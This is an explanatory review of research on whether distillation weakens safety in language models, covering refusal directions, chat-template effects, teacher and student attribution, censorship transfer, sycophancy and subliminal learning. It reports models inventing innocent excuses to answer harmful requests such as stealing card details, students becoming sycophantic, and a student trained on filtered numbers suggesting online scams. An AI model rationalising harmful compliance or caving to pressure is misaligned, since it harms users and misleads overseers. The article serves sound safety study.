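### The refusal direction

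Do refusals disappear from the weights, or does something else override them? To find out, researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, the result is the refusal direction:

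$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmless}}]}{\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmful}}] - \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{harmless}}] \big\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, and the expectations are averages over prompts. Chat models largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed this one direction from the activations, and refused harmless instructions when the researchers added it.

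Later, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety and refusing because the model lacks an ability, and found a different direction for each. Steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, though, reducing harmful answers but increasing over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, which found that recognizing harm is separate from refusing. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while it answers.

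Guo and colleagues found something similar after harmless training. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. In the damaged model, the refusal scores still rose through the middle and later layers, but the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher. The model seemed to have kept its tendency to refuse but developed a stronger tendency to comply.

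Some of their further evidence is weaker than it looks. They copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance. But hardly any computation remains after the last layer, so this comes close to copying the safe model's output. They also started the damaged model's answers with an apology, which in one version cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. This also works on a pretrained Llama that never had any safety training, so it can't show that safety training survived. Their best evidence is that ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero.

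### A habit of complying

Research since 2023 also supports the idea that learning to help can work against learning to refuse. Wang and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how the training answers differ from those the model would have given. When the training data contain a helpful answer to a harmless question the model would have refused, the model learns to comply instead. In their experiments, models could also become more compliant with harmful requests, even though every training question and answer was harmless. The more often the original model would have refused the training questions, the more harmful its answers became after training. The effect was small when the model could learn a narrow exception instead of becoming more compliant in general.

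Ordinary Alpaca data did little damage to the three newer assistants tested, presumably because those models would have answered nearly all of the questions anyway. For distillation, this suggests that the risk depends on both the student and the teacher. If the student often over-refuses and the teacher doesn't, the training data will contain many more examples in which the right answer replaces a refusal.

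Long reasoning can also lead a model to comply with harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models from several families, including the R1-Distill students, on 313 harmful requests. Attack success rates were below 5% for the ordinary assistants used for comparison and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models. The threshold for a harmful answer was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Models trained only by reinforcement learning had the same problem, so it can arise without a teacher's reasoning traces.

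In many cases the models came up with an innocent explanation for a harmful request and then complied. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defenses, though nothing in the request suggested this. Excuses of this kind appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. The researchers searched the training data of one model, s1.1, and found none of the phrases common in these excuses, such as "maybe the user", so it hadn't copied the excuses from its teacher.

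When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, so they hadn't lost the ability to recognize harm either. Yong and Bach looked at the activations of s1.1-7B, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on 1,000 science and mathematics examples. At the end of a harmful prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, its activations pointed toward compliance, while the original Qwen's pointed strongly away. Each excuse in the reasoning then pushed the activations further toward compliance and reduced how harmful the request appeared to the model. When the researchers made the model rewrite that sentence without an excuse, neither measure changed much.

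Excuses don't always lead to harmful answers. The researchers trained another version of s1.1 with some safety examples mixed in, and about 37% of its safe answers still contained excuses in the reasoning. That model had become less compliant, so it could write an excuse and still refuse. The general shift toward compliance therefore seems to matter more than the excuses, although the excuses help explain why Jiang and colleagues found reasoning models safer when made to answer without thinking first.

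### The effect of chat templates

Developers can format distillation data as plain text or with a chat template, the set of special tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, and the choice affects how many refusals survive. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, found that models stayed safer when developers left a safety prompt out of the training data and added it only when the model was in use. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal signal that a conversation is harmful is much clearer at the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn than in the text of the answer, which may be why the special tokens matter.

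Budathoki and colleagues tested templates in distillation itself. They used three pairs of assistants: an 8-billion-parameter Llama teaching a 3-billion one, a 9-billion Gemma teaching a 2-billion one, and a 7-billion Qwen teaching a 3-billion one. Each student trained with LoRA for eight passes over 11,435 harmless examples from Dolly, in either chat or plain format. Half of the loss came from the teacher's probabilities and half from Dolly's answers. For comparison, the researchers trained other students on Dolly's answers alone. They tested every student in the ordinary chat format.

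The table gives attack success rates on the two benchmarks where the losses were largest. SORRY-Bench contains 440 requests covering 44 kinds of unsafe content.

| Student | Benchmark | Starting model (%) | Distilled, plain (%) | Distilled, chat (%) | No teacher, chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | SORRY-Bench | 26.72 | 27.36 | 30.86 | 28.71 |
| Llama | HarmBench | 12.18 | 29.81 | 39.75 | 22.50 |
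| Gemma | SORRY-Bench | 16.04 | 19.18 | 51.36 | 53.18 |
| Gemma | HarmBench | 11.56 | 14.25 | 19.56 | 13.25 |
| Qwen | SORRY-Bench | 36.29 | 34.93 | 40.99 | 41.67 |
| Qwen | HarmBench | 17.69 | 17.81 | 30.81 | 31.94 |

In all six rows, distilling in chat format weakened refusals more than distilling in plain format. The same was true on the other two benchmarks, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, where no distilled student's attack success rate exceeded 11%.

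The teacher's probabilities don't seem to be the main cause. Gemma's large decline on SORRY-Bench was slightly larger without a teacher, and Qwen's results were about the same either way. Distillation did look worse for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench, but the gap shrank with other loss functions. With reverse KL, Llama's HarmBench rate after chat distillation was 26.63%, much closer to the 22.50% without a teacher. Llama's odd rise to 29.81% in plain format also disappeared with reverse KL, and the rate was 12.56%. That rise is therefore poor evidence that distillation weakens refusals regardless of format.

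(The paper's results for training without a teacher contain errors. On AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the Llama and Gemma figures appear to be fractions in a table of percentages. Llama's JailbreakBench score of "0.07" looks like a fall of more than seven points from 7.25%, but it almost certainly means 7%. Gemma's plain-format score on SORRY-Bench is 28.71% in one table and 17.80% in another.)

Budathoki and colleagues gave the student and teacher different formats and concluded that the student's format is the main cause of the damage. Their figures for the two largest losses are below.

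| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench (%) | Llama, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 19.18 | 29.81 |
| Plain | Chat | 16.90 | 11.44 |
| Chat | Plain | 18.33 | 13.44 |
| Chat | Chat | 51.36 | 39.75 |

These numbers don't fit their conclusion well. When the student used the chat format and the teacher used plain text, the student stayed within about two points of its starting model. Losses were large when both used the chat format and, for Llama, also when both used plain text. The student's use of the chat format may still be necessary for the worst damage, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

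The Gemma figures suggest another explanation. Gemma reached 53.18% when trained in chat format without a teacher. Adding a plain-text teacher lowered this to 18.33%, although half the loss still came from the same Dolly answers. The mismatched teacher seems to have prevented the damage, perhaps by keeping the student from learning Dolly's style. The paper doesn't report how well these mixed students did at the task, which would help test this explanation.

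Fine-tuning may also have weakened the teachers' own refusals. The paper describes the teachers as fine-tuned, and in a separate test, training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma in chat format raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.05% to 46.36%. If the student learned from a teacher in that condition, some of the student's drop in refusals may have come from the teacher.

The researchers also measured how far the refusal direction moved, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. After chat-format distillation, the similarity to the starting model's direction was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. After plain-format distillation, it was at least 0.97 for all three. The chat-format students' activations for harmful and harmless prompts were less clearly separated, and in Gemma the gap between them fell by more than half.

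The shift doesn't predict how much safety a student loses. Qwen's direction moved about as far as Gemma's, but its SORRY-Bench rate rose by 5 points and Gemma's by 35. The harmless prompts in this measurement also came from Dolly, the dataset that the students trained on, so part of the shift may reflect what they learned about Dolly. In a test on only 40 harmful requests, adding the starting model's refusal direction to the plain-format students made them safer. Adding it to the chat-format students would have been a more useful test, because it would have shown whether the direction restored their lost refusals.

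A simpler explanation for much of the template effect is that training changes a model most in the format it trains on. Plain-format distillation left the chat-format refusals mostly intact, but it also taught the students less. Gemma's score for matching reference answers rose by 1.3 points, versus 7.8 after chat-format distillation. Budathoki and colleagues rejected this objection because the plain-format Llama student had a lower task score but a higher HarmBench rate than the chat-format Llama trained without a teacher. Their argument depends on the 29.81% figure, which disappeared with other losses.

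Their tests in plain format support the simpler explanation. The plain-format Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate rose from 19.92% to 40.99%, and Qwen's from 44.92% to 57.65%, which was worse than after chat-format distillation. The chat-format tests had mostly failed to detect this damage. The researchers recommend distilling in plain format and deploying in chat format, which keeps more refusals in ordinary use. It would help much less with downloadable weights, since anyone running the model can leave out the chat template.

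## How can one tell whether the teacher, the starting model or the data is responsible?

The only way to tell is to change one of the three at a time. A student that is less safe than its starting model may have learned its teacher's weaknesses. The starting model's refusals may also have been so shallow that any training would have weakened them, or the prompts may do damage whichever model answers them. Results from a single student can't separate these explanations, because its developers chose the teacher, the starting model and the prompts together.

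### The runs a causal claim needs

Suppose researchers have one starting model and one set of harmless prompts. They train three copies of the model on those prompts, with answers from a safe teacher, from a less safe teacher, and from the starting model itself. Then they send the same harmful requests to all three students and to the untouched starting model. The change in attack success rate for the less safe teacher's student splits into three parts:

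$$A_{\text{weak}} - A_{\text{start}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{self}} - A_{\text{start}})}_{\text{further training}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{safe}} - A_{\text{self}})}_{\text{another model's text}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{weak}} - A_{\text{safe}})}_{\text{the less safe teacher}}$$

In a hypothetical example, the starting model answers 10% of the requests harmfully, the self-taught student 12%, the safe teacher's student 20% and the less safe teacher's student 35%. Of the 25-point rise, 2 points come from further training, 8 from learning another model's text and 15 from having the less safe teacher. Comparing only the less safe teacher's student with the starting model would wrongly attribute all 25 points to the teacher.

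We can attribute those 15 points to the teacher's safety only if the two teachers are otherwise alike. If the safe one also writes shorter answers or knows less, those differences may account for part of the gap. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, avoid this problem by making safer and less safe teachers from the same model. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (altering the models' activations as they ran) to weaken their safety by varying amounts, then trained students on harmless data from each version. The students inherited some of the weakness.

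The self-taught run is a gentler test than it looks. If the starting model samples its answers in the ordinary way and then trains on all of them, the average gradient at the start is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y p(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

A model trained on its own answers has nothing to learn except noise, because it already writes that way. (Developers who self-distill usually keep only the correct answers or add hints, which gives the model something to learn.) Such a run can't reveal damage that any unfamiliar text would do, so it helps to add answers from people or from a second teacher that is just as safe. *What the Abstention Option Measures* does this.

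Researchers test the effect of the starting model by distilling the same teacher into several starting models, using the same prompts. If the teacher alone determined the result, the students would all end up about equally safe. They test the effect of the prompts by keeping the teacher and starting model the same and changing the prompts, for example by replacing mathematics problems with general instructions.

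Comparing a distilled model with an assistant that another team trained isolates none of this. Most of the comparisons for the R1-Distill models are of this kind, since five of the six students started from models that had only been pretrained. The gap between such a student and the assistant is

$$A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{assistant}} = (A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{start}}) + (A_{\text{start}} - A_{\text{assistant}})$$

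and the second bracket measures how much good the other team's safety training did. If the pretrained model gives harmful answers 60% of the time, the student 45% and the assistant 10%, the student looks 35 points worse than the assistant even though distillation made it 15 points safer.

### A medical teacher that wasn't safe

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) tested the teacher, the starting model and the student. The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model, and the starting model was Llama-3 8B. Jahan and Sun trained the student with LoRA on 25,000 of the teacher's answers to harmless medical questions. They then gave each model 50 handwritten harmful prompts in ten medical categories, and Llama Guard marked each answer safe or unsafe.

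The paper reports percentages, but with 50 prompts the counts are more informative. The 95% confidence intervals below are calculated from the counts by Wilson's method. The last column gives the paper's results on 5,000 more prompts, which a model produced by rewording harmful ones.

| Model | Unsafe answers out of 50 | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) | Rate on 5,000 reworded prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
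| Starting model | 23 | 46 | 33–60 | 47.66 |
| Teacher | 33 | 66 | 52–78 | 48.88 |
| Student | 43 | 86 | 74–93 | 65.28 |

The teacher's interval overlaps both of the others, but comparing intervals understates the evidence for a difference because all three models answered the same prompts. Jahan and Sun also report how often each pair of models got the same verdict, which shows that the student and teacher disagreed on 10 prompts. The student gave exactly 10 more unsafe responses than the teacher, so it must have been the unsafe one in every disagreement. If the two were equally safe, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of all 10 falling the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.002.

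| Pair | Only the first was unsafe | Only the second was unsafe | Probability of a split this uneven if equally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Student and starting model | 21 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Teacher and starting model | 13 | 3 | 0.02 |

So the student became less safe than its starting model on these prompts, and chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. In the terms used earlier, it failed on both retention and transfer.

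But Jahan and Sun conclude that the teacher's good alignment failed to pass to the student. This conclusion requires a well-aligned teacher. The paper lists the teacher's safety as an assumption, but its own test contradicts it. Meditron, the teacher, gave unsafe answers to two thirds of the handwritten prompts, 10 more than the student's starting model. On the reworded prompts, the two models gave nearly the same number of unsafe answers. A student that copied this teacher perfectly would also have become less safe on the handwritten prompts, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a well-aligned teacher's safety passes to its student.

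The prompt-level results can't show whether the student copied the teacher. The student stayed safe on only seven prompts. The teacher was safe on all seven, but the starting model was safe on six of them, so they may have been the easiest prompts to handle safely. The student's writing doesn't show much imitation either. On BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, the starting model's answers to harmless questions scored 0.50 against the teacher's, and the student's scored 0.42. On another similarity measure, the student scored slightly higher than the starting model, 0.35 compared with 0.32. By both measures, the student resembled its starting model more than it resembled the teacher.

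Another of the paper's measures raises doubts about the teacher's score itself. Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 harmful prompts (14%), yet Llama Guard marked 33 of its answers unsafe. Either Llama Guard flagged at least 26 answers that the paper doesn't count as substantive, such as evasions and refusals, or one of the two figures is wrong.

Jahan and Sun also varied the data. After training on 1,000 examples from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the student gave 34 unsafe answers out of 50. After training on more than 20,000 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it gave 42. Since the sets differ in both size and content, either could explain the increase. Even after training on the small set, the student gave 11 more unsafe answers than the starting model, which fits the idea that nearly any training on direct answers would have done some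 damage. Training one student on Llama-3's own answers to the same questions, and another on a safe medical model's answers, would test that idea.

### Seven teachers and six students

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, paired each of seven teachers with each of six starting models to produce 42 students. They set out to teach safety using deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

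The training data start with prompts, some harmful and some not, each with a label such as "violence" or "privacy". A teacher that can reason receives each prompt and the written policy for its category, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. The researchers then remove the policy, so the student sees only the prompt, reasoning and answer, and must learn to apply the policy from memory. A separate model filters out bad examples before the student trains on the rest. Reinforcement learning often follows.

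The teachers were the six R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen. The starting models were small assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives attack success rates, measured before any reinforcement learning, on WildJailbreak, which has 2,000 prompts and is the largest of the paper's three safety tests.

| Starting model | Before (%) | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B | Llama 70B | QwQ 32B |
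|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 48.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 | 11.6 | 14.0 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.1 | 26.4 | 21.9 | 26.5 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 18.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.7 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 11.0 | 44.1 | 25.6 | 47.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | not given | 18.2 | 24.3 | 41.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 | 20.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 25.1 | 35.5 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
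| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.4 | 22.2 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 54.2 |

Safety training usually helped, but the student ended up less safe than it began in 13 of the 35 pairs with a known starting rate. In four of those 13, the difference was less than 2 points. On StrongREJECT, whose requests are plainer, the student became less safe in only 6 of the 35 pairs.

The table also shows that results from a single pair of teacher and starting model can be misleading. With the 70-billion-parameter teacher, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 18.7% to 47.3%, but Qwen2.5 14B fell from 35.4% to 19.3%. Anyone who had run only the first experiment would have called it a bad teacher. The 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher produced the safest version of Llama 3.2 1B but nearly the least safe version of Gemma.

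A standard analysis of variance on these 42 rates puts numbers on this. Average differences between the teachers account for 39% of the variance, average differences between the starting models for 11%, and the particular pairing for the other 50%. Nearly all of the teachers' share comes from QwQ. Without it, the teachers account for only 5%, the starting models for 34% and the pairing for 61%. So "is it the teacher or the starting model?" may often have no general answer, because the effect of one depends on the other. (Each rate seems to come from one training run, so some of what looks like pairing could be luck. Sampling error on 2,000 prompts is only about 2 points either way.)

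QwQ's students may also have had problems other than safety. The Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B students solved only 4.1% and 5.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

Pathmanathan and Huang report that larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students weren't safer. Averaged over the six starting models, the WildJailbreak rate was 20.2% with the smallest Qwen teacher and 24.8% with the 32-billion-parameter one. The filter may be part of the reason. It removes unsafe answers before training, so the teacher's lapses mostly don't reach the student, whose safety then depends on how well it can learn from the teacher's reasoning. Students of the small teachers lost more ability, though. Qwen2.5 14B solved 44.2% of the GSM8K problems after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher and 87.1% after learning from the 32-billion one.

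### Do the unsafe answers come from the starting model?

When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, they found that many prompts with an unsafe first answer got safe answers more than half the time. They suspected that the unsafe ones were remnants of the starting model. To check, they compared the two models' probabilities at each token of the prompt and answer:

$$\overline{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l}) \,\|\, p_{\text{start}}(\cdot \mid t_{<l})\big)$$

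Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $t_{<l}$ is the text before position $l$. The divergence was lower on average for unsafe answers, so the student behaved more like its starting model when it wrote them. The cosine similarity between the two models' activations at the last token separated safe from unsafe answers more clearly than the divergence did.

This suggests a fix that needs no further training. The developer samples eight answers, runs each through both models, and returns the one whose activations are least like the starting model's. With activations from layer 12, this cut attack success rates by an average of 28.2% on DAN (a set of jailbreaks), 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT. These are relative cuts, so a rate of 20% would fall to about 14%. After reinforcement learning, the cuts were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%. Picking one of the eight at random made almost no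 difference, so the gain doesn't come from sampling alone. Picking the answer the student was most confident in raised attack success rates sharply, by 87% on StrongREJECT.

The fix reduces utility by more than the paper's phrase "minimal loss in utility" suggests, and it also uses eight answers per question. Scores fell by an average of 7.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% on a selection of MMLU subjects. For Qwen2.5 14B trained with the 14-billion-parameter teacher, the fix reduced the StrongREJECT rate from 11.8% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the MMLU score from 59.8% to 43.4%. For Llama 3.2 1B with the same teacher, the fix raised the WildJailbreak rate from 44.1% to 49.1%.

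The evidence that the starting model is responsible is also weaker than it seems. Training taught these students to discuss policies and refuse, so a refusal will look unlike the starting model's output, and a helpful answer will look more like it, whether or not it is harmful. If the method partly selects for refusals over helpful answers, one would expect it to lose MMLU points, as it did. The results for Llama 3.2 1B are even harder to attribute to the starting model. With the 70-billion-parameter teacher, its unsafe rate was 28.6 points above its starting rate, so on at least 28.6% of the prompts it gave an unsafe answer where the starting model had given a safe one, and those failures can't simply be left over from before training.

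In one of the paper's controls, the researchers applied the same method to ordinary assistants, using their pretrained base models for comparison, and attack success rates hardly changed. The inconsistency therefore seems to come from training a model to reason about safety rather than from instruction training in general.

### Does a Chinese teacher pass on its censorship?

Political censorship makes a good test case because a teacher can be heavily censored while the starting model is almost uncensored. CTGT, an AI company, ran such a test in July 2026. Its founder, Cyril Gorlla, described it in *Show HN*, posted on the forum Hacker News under the username cgorlla. The teacher was DeepSeek V4 Flash, the starting model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the subject was finance.

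The training was a form of on-policy distillation. The student worked through a finance problem, and the researchers inserted a short hint where it made a mistake. The student then continued from the hint and was trained on roughly the next 100 tokens with a reverse KL loss. DeepSeek wrote the hints in one version, and GPT-OSS wrote its own in the other. According to *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an account of the test by the security company Penligent, the two versions were intended to differ only in who wrote the hints.

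To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of questions, one on a subject sensitive in China and one on a comparable subject elsewhere. One pair matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored how fully and accurately each answer dealt with the facts, from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human ones. Subtracting the score from 100 gives an avoidance score, and the difference within each pair is the gap:

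$$G = \text{avoidance}_{\text{sensitive}} - \text{avoidance}_{\text{control}}$$

$G$ measures selective avoidance rather than general reluctance, because a model that is evasive about every famine would have a gap near zero. Penligent reports the averages.

| Model | Sensitive | Control | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (starting model) | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
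| GPT-OSS-120B, own hints | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek's hints | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |

The DeepSeek-taught student didn't move toward its teacher at all. If anything it moved slightly away, though not by a statistically significant amount. (Gorlla wrote that every student stayed within one point of its starting model. Penligent's figures put this one 1.8 points away, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

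Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the DeepSeek model, when asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, claimed there was no evidence that they existed, while the student described evidence of "internment-type facilities". The headline is misleading because the student started out as an American model that already answered such questions, so no censorship was undone.

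The result was worth checking, although several Hacker News readers called it obvious because finance problems don't mention Chinese politics. Students have picked up traits from data with no visible trace of them, but mostly when teacher and student came from the same starting model, and these two didn't. The teacher also had very little chance to influence the student. Penligent counts 176 on-policy training examples, which at 100 tokens each comes to fewer than 18,000 tokens, and the student wrote the continuations itself. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its R1-Distill students on some 800,000 full answers.

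The self-taught version was a good precaution, but it would have been more useful if the DeepSeek-taught student had changed, because it would then have helped to tell whether the hints or the finance training was responsible. The test lacks a case where one would expect censorship to transfer, which is needed to show that the method can detect it. CTGT plans to try a Chinese teacher with a Chinese starting model such as Qwen. As Semafor notes, the company tested only one pairing and didn't look at general safety, so we can't tell from the result whether refusals of dangerous requests would survive.

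Censorship could spread more easily when the training data include censored answers. *R1dacted* (2025) tests ways of using such data to put censorship into a student through distillation. It also examines the censorship in R1's own distilled versions, where the source is also hard to identify. Four of the six R1-Distill students started from Qwen models, which come from a Chinese company, so any censorship in them could have come from the starting model as easily as from R1. The other two started from Llama models and are better evidence about the teacher.

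### What a convincing study would report

It would give the attack success rates of the teachers, starting models and students on the same prompts, with the same judge, and publish the verdict for each prompt so that others can make paired comparisons. It would also need far more than 50 prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two models that get different verdicts on a share $d$ of the prompts, researchers need roughly

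$$n \approx \frac{7.84\, d}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. If the models differ on 20% of them, a 5-point difference takes about 630 prompts. With 50, only differences of about 18 points or more would reliably show up.

Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs, so each student should be trained several times with different random seeds. Two starting models, three sources of answers (a safe teacher, a less safe version of it, and the starting model itself) and three seeds make 18 runs. Jahan and Sun trained their 8-billion-parameter student in 16 GPU-hours. At that rate, all 18 runs would take about 290 GPU-hours, which a university group could easily manage.

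Studies should also compare students' task scores, because a student that learned nothing from its teacher will not inherit its safe or unsafe behaviour either. If the safe teacher's students improve less at mathematics than the unsafe teacher's, they may be safer only because training changed them less. A study that finds no transfer should include at least one pairing where transfer is likely, such as a teacher and student from the same starting model, with the fault plainly present in the training data.

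## Can a student inherit a teacher's flaws from data that look clean?

Yes. Researchers have shown this several times, although the effect is erratic and depends heavily on how they train the student.

Students can inherit some flaws because those flaws appear in the text they train on. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, compared translation students with models of the same size trained on the original data. Although the students never saw those data directly, they memorized more of them, by 3.4% on one measure and 57% on another. They also hallucinated more often. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports that vision-language students also pick up their teacher's biases and failures through on-policy distillation. Few studies have measured how social bias passes from a particular teacher to its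 student, and *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) warns that distillation can change a model's biases in ways that ordinary performance scores miss.

Developers can at least look for flaws of this kind in the training data, but other flaws have passed to students through data in which nobody could find them.

### Flattery from neutral examples

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found such a case in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. The researchers asked each version factual questions that it could answer, then pushed back with lines such as "Are you sure?" and counted how often it gave up its correct answer. The rate rose from 12.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 31.6% after the next stage, direct preference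 optimization (DPO).

DPO trains on pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. For nearly half of OLMo's pairs, Qwen3-32B generated the chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected one. Under pressure, the large model abandons a correct answer 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the small one.

Almost nothing in the pairs resembles this behavior. A user corrects the model on a fact in only 11 of some 260,000 examples, and the model doesn't wrongly back down in any of them. A language-model judge found that the chosen answers agreed with users no more than the rejected ones did. Yet training on the Qwen pairs alone raised the student's sycophancy rate to 38.1%, and training with the chosen and rejected answers swapped lowered it to 0.6%. The student became far more sycophantic than either teacher, presumably because DPO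 exaggerates the difference between the two teachers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO.

Across 15 pairs of teachers, the ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates predicted the student's rate fairly well ($R^2 = 0.76$), but it didn't explain every result. Qwen3-14B backs down slightly less often than Qwen3-4B (5.3% and 6.7%), yet training the student to prefer the larger model's answers still raised its rate to 24.5%. That looks like an effect of ability rather than sycophancy. With the OLMo-2 models, by contrast, training the student to prefer the weaker but more sycophantic 7-billion-parameter model's answers raised the rate to 17.9%, while preferring the stronger model's left it at 11.9%.

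### Traits in lists of numbers

OLMo's training data were ordinary conversations, but a trait can also pass through data with no apparent meaning, as Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published the following year. They gave a model a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told it to love a particular animal, such as cats. They then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything else. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23% to 38% of the data. They trained the original model on the remaining numbers, without the system prompt. When they asked this student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's.

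In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait from data that neither mention nor show it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10,000 lists of numbers. At the best training settings, the share of answers that mentioned cats rose from 9.5% to 39.0%. Cloud and colleagues saw strong, consistent effects when they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and less consistent ones in open models. They also passed traits through code and reasoning traces.

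Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless love of cats. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment. They told a teacher to be evil, had it write lists of numbers, and trained students on 10,000 to 40,000 of the filtered lists. They trained a control student on numbers that the same model wrote without the evil prompt. On 300 open-ended questions, the control gave unsafe answers 2.0% of the time. The evil teacher's students did so 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 lists and 33.7% after 40,000. When asked how to make a quick buck, one of the evil teacher's students suggested online scams, while the control suggested selling unused belongings.

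On a separate set of harmful requests, the students were about as likely as before to begin their replies with a refusal such as "Sorry". A developer who tested only for refusals would probably have missed the change.

### Why a shared start matters

Subliminal learning works most reliably when the teacher and student come from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives a version of the argument short enough to sketch.

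Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's weights then move by a small amount $\Delta$ as it acquires a trait. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for a model's outputs on input $x$, and $J_x$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs have changed by

$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta) - f(x;\theta_0) \approx J_x\Delta$$

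The student now takes one small step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its weights move by

$$d \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^\top J_x\big]\Delta$$

The dot product of the two movements shows whether they point the same way:

$$d\cdot\Delta \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's direction, but never away. If the teacher learned its trait by taking a small step down the gradient of some loss, the student's step can't raise that loss either, again to a first approximation. This holds for any inputs $x$, including lists of numbers.

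The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the gap between the two models' outputs then mostly reflects their different histories. Even when they start from the same weights, the theorem covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the effect.

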